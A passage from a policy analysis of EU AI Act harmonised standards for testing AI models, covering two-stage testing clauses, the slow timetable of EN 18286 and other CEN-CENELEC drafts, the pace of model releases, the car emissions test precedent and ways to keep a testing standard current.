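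Under the combined form, most of the effort goes to tests whose results could change a decision. This form also weakens the objection that a minimum becomes a maximum in practice, at least for models near the threshold.

It works only if the minimum is good enough to show which models are near the threshold. In the earlier example, the first laboratory got a model to solve only 8 tasks when it could solve 27. With a trigger at 10, that test would not have led to a deeper one. The minimum therefore needs to include a decent scaffold as well as a number of attempts, and the trigger should be well below the threshold. Providers also have an incentive to put in less effort when a model is close to the trigger, for example when it has solved nine tasks.

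The standard must set the trigger itself. If the trigger depended on a threshold in the company's own safety policy, the company could avoid the second stage by setting a high threshold.

Suppose Annex ZA matches the whole combined clause to Article 55(1)(a). A provider could then claim the presumption after the first stage if its model solved 6 tasks, but only after finishing the second if it solved 14. An auditor could check both stages from the logs. If the final result were 19, the authority would have to presume that the provider had tested properly, but not that the model was really below 20.

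The result would be much worse if the second sentence said only that the provider "shall test further as appropriate". A provider with a model near the threshold would have to prove that its extra testing was enough, with little guidance from the standard. The presumption of conformity would then be strongest for models far from the threshold, which matter least.

If a committee could not agree on an exact second stage, it could limit Annex ZA to models below the trigger. Article 40(1) seems to allow this, since it limits the presumption to what a standard covers. The Commission might achieve the same result by restricting the citation, as it did for radio equipment. Providers of models above the trigger would then get no presumption for their testing. They could probably still use the code of practice to show compliance, if the standard replaces the code only for the duties and models it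 covers.

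## How long standards take and how fast testing methods change

Exact wording is useful only if the figures in it are still valid when providers apply them. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took nearly 41 months from the Commission's request to citation. At the time of the request, no leading AI model had a setting for how long to reason, which is now one of the first things a tester has to choose.

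### The timetable of the first standard

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request, M/593 | 0 |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes | 23 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request with M/613 | 25 |
| 31 August 2025 | Second deadline passes | 27 |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry on EN 18286 opens | 29 |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes | 32 |
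| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect | 41 |

The second deadline was never realistic. The European Commission set it only ten weeks ahead, two months after CEN-CENELEC had told Euronews that the work would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025). Slides by JTC 21's secretariat, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the deadline as August 2026. That would have made more sense, but the request itself says August 2025.

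Drafting before the enquiry took 29 of the 41 months. Quality management was probably one of the easier subjects, since companies have run quality management systems for decades. A standard on attack testing would have less established practice to build on.

The Commission and the secretariat explain the delay differently. At a committee meeting in November 2025, Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In its slides, the secretariat cites the novelty of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Both sets of problems would make it harder to standardise an attack budget, which requires people who know how to attack models and can also write a clause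 that an auditor can apply.

Suppose the draft of EN 18286 had set a minimum of fifty attempts when the enquiry opened. That figure would have been almost a year old at citation. It would be 25 months old when the first high-risk duties start in December 2027, and more than five and a half years old by July 2031, the deadline for CEN and CENELEC to review the standard.

### The other drafts

All the other standards in the request were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. ETUC's newsletter gives the dates planned as of December 2025, most of which slipped. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the drafts as of July.

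| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, prEN 18228 | Finish the draft by mid-December | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | New version before Christmas | Draft of May 2026 |
| Logging, prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, together with transparency and human oversight | Enquiry draft of May 2026, on logging alone |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026, as prEN 18229-2 | No longer in prEN 18229-2, which now covers transparency |
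| Conformity assessment, prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development in July 2026 |
| Datasets and bias, prEN 18284 and 18283 | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development in July 2026 |

The change to prEN 18229-2 matters for testing because JTC 21 had planned to cover accuracy and robustness there, in the second part of a two-part framework. The July list has three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and no separate entry for accuracy and robustness. The list includes only the committee's major projects, so the subject may have moved elsewhere, but the committee has evidently changed its plan.

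The cybersecurity draft, the one most relevant to testing depth, needed a comprehensive rewrite after the Commission reviewed it in late 2025. According to ETUC, the Commission had listed improvements the text needed before it could support a presumption of conformity.

The working group received more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management text. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body (DIN, 2026). If the steps after the enquiry take as long as they did for EN 18286, citation will come in early August 2027. That is about four months before the first high-risk duties begin but five months after M/613 expires, so the Commission may have to extend or replace its request again.

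### Publishing first and answering comments later

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.

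The boards also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the enquiry stage. In that case JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts preparing right after publication.

Skipping the vote by itself saves only weeks. Postponing the comments could save much more, since nearly six months passed between the end of the enquiry on EN 18286 and its adoption.

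Suppose a draft requires ten attempts at each attack, and a consumer group submits evidence during the enquiry that attacks often succeed on the fiftieth. Normally the working group has to deal with that comment before the formal vote. Under the exceptional procedure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with ten attempts and leave the objection for the next edition. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard.

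The procedure does have one legal advantage. The Commission told JTC 21 that it would assess every draft before the enquiry. Each comment the committee then accepts introduces some wording that Commission officials have not checked, so a text that hardly changes stays close to the version they assessed.

ETUC reported in November 2025 that some of JTC 21's own experts had raised concerns about the October decisions and that the committee's chair had drawn up an implementation plan in response. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts about working methods, participation rules and governance. The consumer body ANEC accepts that standards should arrive on time but insists in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. The European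 Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that this concern remained as of 27 November 2026.

An earlier decision got less attention but affects testing more directly. On 30 September 2025 the boards paused registration of new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. A proposal for a standard on eliciting the capabilities of general-purpose models would have had to wait.

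### Moving the legal deadline

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules should start only once standards and other support were available. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, set fixed dates instead. It delayed the rules for listed uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original date for listed uses.

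The preamble names delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. The extra time will help testing if JTC 21 uses it to improve the drafts. If the committee finishes early and does not update the text afterwards, the figures will be older when providers start using them than they would have been under the original timetable.

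The Commission also wants to change the system behind the delays. It counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. By October 2026 it had proposed a regulation to replace the EU's general law on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among the problems with the current law. The Parliament and the Council still have to pass the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the current drafts.

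### General-purpose models: 2030 or later

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the code of practice before starting on standards for general-purpose models. Companies might therefore have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

Nothing since then suggests an earlier date. According to the European Parliament, the Commission was still pointing companies to the code in October 2026. If the Commission adopted a request on 1 January 2027 and the process took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be cited in late May 2030. A first standard on testing would probably take longer than one on quality management, so 2030 looks optimistic.

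### What changes in 41 months

The number of model generations in one standards cycle depends on what counts as a generation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was smaller and took nine months. Gringras and Salahshoor describe the two Claude models as one major version and one model tier apart. They also note that leading companies release new models every few weeks or months. The last row below assumes one release every three months.

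| What counts as a generation | Interval | In 41 months, from request to citation | In 25 months, from the enquiry to the first high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole version number, as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| A step like Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 9 months | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Any new release from one company | 3 months | 14 | 8 |

The middle row is the most useful for testing, because a step of that size can change which test settings matter. In early 2023 testers had GPT-3.5 and the new GPT-4, neither of which had a reasoning mode. By May 2026 the leading models had adjustable reasoning and used tools inside scaffolds. A protocol written in May 2023 could have specified prompts and the number of attempts, but it would not have covered reasoning effort. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests changed even faster. Larger token budgets rarely made a difference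 in them before late 2025 but mattered a great deal soon after.

Small losses from several test settings compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine features of a test, such as the tools and the reasoning mode. If each feature preserves 90% of what the model can do, and the losses are independent, the test shows only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the model's ability. At 95% each, it shows 63%. These figures are not predictions, because real settings interact and a good scaffold can partly make up for a small token budget, but they suggest that a standard needs more than one up-to-date figure.

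Benchmarks also become obsolete. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks that people had checked for quality. In February 2026, it said the benchmark was no longer useful (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark had lasted 18 months, less than half the time EN 18286 took. If JTC 21 had written it into a draft standard on the day it was released, and that standard had taken as long as EN 18286, the benchmark would have been obsolete before the standard was cited.

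### Published research is behind too

Under M/613, drafters are to follow accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, which in effect means relying partly on published research. Much of that research tests old models. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to compare the models in academic evaluations with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

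Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. At that pace, the 10.45-point gap corresponds to about a year of progress. This conversion is rough, because some researchers choose a cheaper model when a better one is already available. The gap is also much smaller, 3.52 points or about four months, among the 746 papers that give a test date and test models scored on the index. For most of the other papers, the audit had to estimate the date.

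Even the smaller gap adds to a standard's lag, because a committee that relies on these papers starts with evidence about models that were already behind and then spends years on its own text. About half of the abstracts also describe their findings as about "AI" rather than particular models, so a drafter could easily mistake a weak result from an old model for a limit of the technology. The audit covers fields such as medicine, law and education, so it is more relevant to high-risk systems than to tests of dangerous capabilities.

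### The car test that manufacturers learned to pass

Fixed tests had this problem long before AI. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) measured a car's fuel consumption and emissions in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers for 20 minutes, following a set speed schedule over 11 km. The urban part of the cycle dated from about 1970 and the faster part from about 1990.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared cars' official CO₂ figures with their emissions in everyday driving. Real emissions were about 8% higher than the official figures in 2001 and about 39% higher in 2017.

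The test cycle had hardly changed in those years. Manufacturers had learned to use the tolerances in the test rules, for instance by choosing favourable tyres and test weights. They also added technology that helped more in the laboratory than on the road. One example was systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, which helped more in the test because cars spent a lot of it standing still.

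A United Nations body adopted a replacement, the WLTP, in 2014. The EU applied it to new car models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The WLTP test is longer and faster, covering 23 km in 30 minutes, and has stricter rules on preparing the car. The EU also introduced road tests for nitrogen oxides and particles, in which a car drives in ordinary traffic with portable measuring equipment. At first, the road tests allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

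The new laboratory test was better, but the ICCT found that the gap soon grew again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022.

The EU writes its technical rules for cars into law, so CEN and its voting procedure did not cause this delay. Any fixed test gives manufacturers time to adapt to it. Cars change more slowly than AI models, and the rules still fell far behind. The road test is the more useful precedent for AI because traffic and weather vary, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for one exact sequence of speeds. The AI Office's power to test a model in its own way could serve the same purpose alongside a fixed protocol.

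### Ways to keep a standard current

Drafters can update a test in several ways without starting again, but the presumption of conformity limits each of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of a finished standard before deciding whether to cite it. Any later changes to the text will not have been through that review.

A standard can refer to a test method in another document. A dated reference names one edition, while an undated one means whichever edition is current. Undated references would keep a test up to date without further work by JTC 21, but the presumption could hardly extend to the new editions. If the other document required 100 attempts when the Commission reviewed the standard, and a later edition cut this to ten, a provider that made ten attempts would be claiming legal protection for a figure that the Commission never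 approved. Under M/613, a clause that merely refers to another standard also cannot be presented as covering the legal requirements in it. A dated reference avoids the uncertainty about later editions, but it goes out of date along with the standard.

Specialist groups maintain the lists of known attacks used in smart-card certification. An AI standard could fix the number of attempts and the records to keep, and require testers to try every attack on a list that an expert group updates each quarter. This is the most promising way to keep up with new attacks. The Commission could assess the fixed clauses and the first version of the list, but not later versions.

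If the group may only add attacks to the list, a provider that follows the newest version keeps its presumption of conformity, because it has still done everything the Commission assessed. A provider that ignores the additions could still claim the presumption for the original version. The additions would mainly give an authority evidence that the older test no longer reflected the state of the art. If the group could also remove attacks, a provider might lose its presumption by following the newest list.

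The Commission's regulation on EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on Common Criteria, lists the supporting technical documents by version in an annex. A new version gets legal force when the Commission amends the annex. The AI Act has no equivalent for documents attached to a harmonised standard.

The presumption of conformity can attach to a standard revised on a schedule, because the Commission assesses and cites the new edition. But EN 18286 took almost a year to get from the start of the enquiry to citation, so a revision would take about that long even if the drafting took no time.

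Suppose JTC 21 put all its figures in a short separate standard and published a new edition every two years. Each figure would be about one year old when cited and three years old just before it was replaced. With a new model generation every nine months, the test would be between one and four generations behind. This is much better than the usual five-year review and probably good enough for setting the number of attempts or the rules on logs, but it is too slow for setting token budgets.

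Standards bodies also publish technical specifications, which need less agreement than a full standard and suit subjects that are still developing. According to ETUC, ISO and IEC are preparing one on red teaming as part 7 of their series on AI testing. But Article 40(1) gives the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, and a technical specification is not one. JTC 21's technical reports have even less legal weight. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one that contains no requirements and "will not lead to presumption of conformity". A technical specification could still be a good way to try out an attack budget for a year or two before JTC 21 moves the parts that work into a standard.

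The code of practice is the fastest of these texts to change. Its drafters produced a final text about nine months after they were appointed, roughly one model generation, and under Article 56 of the AI Act the AI Office is to encourage reviews of such codes. A revision could add minimum token budgets or attack hours without waiting for JTC 21. The code gives no presumption of conformity, so revising it would not extend that presumption to unassessed text.

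A regularly revised code would remain useful even after the Commission cited a standard on testing. If the standard required 50 attempts and the newest code required 500 with fine-tuning, a provider that stopped at 50 could still claim the presumption of conformity. But the Commission could use the code, as a recent document written by experts, to argue that 50 attempts no longer reflected the state of the art.
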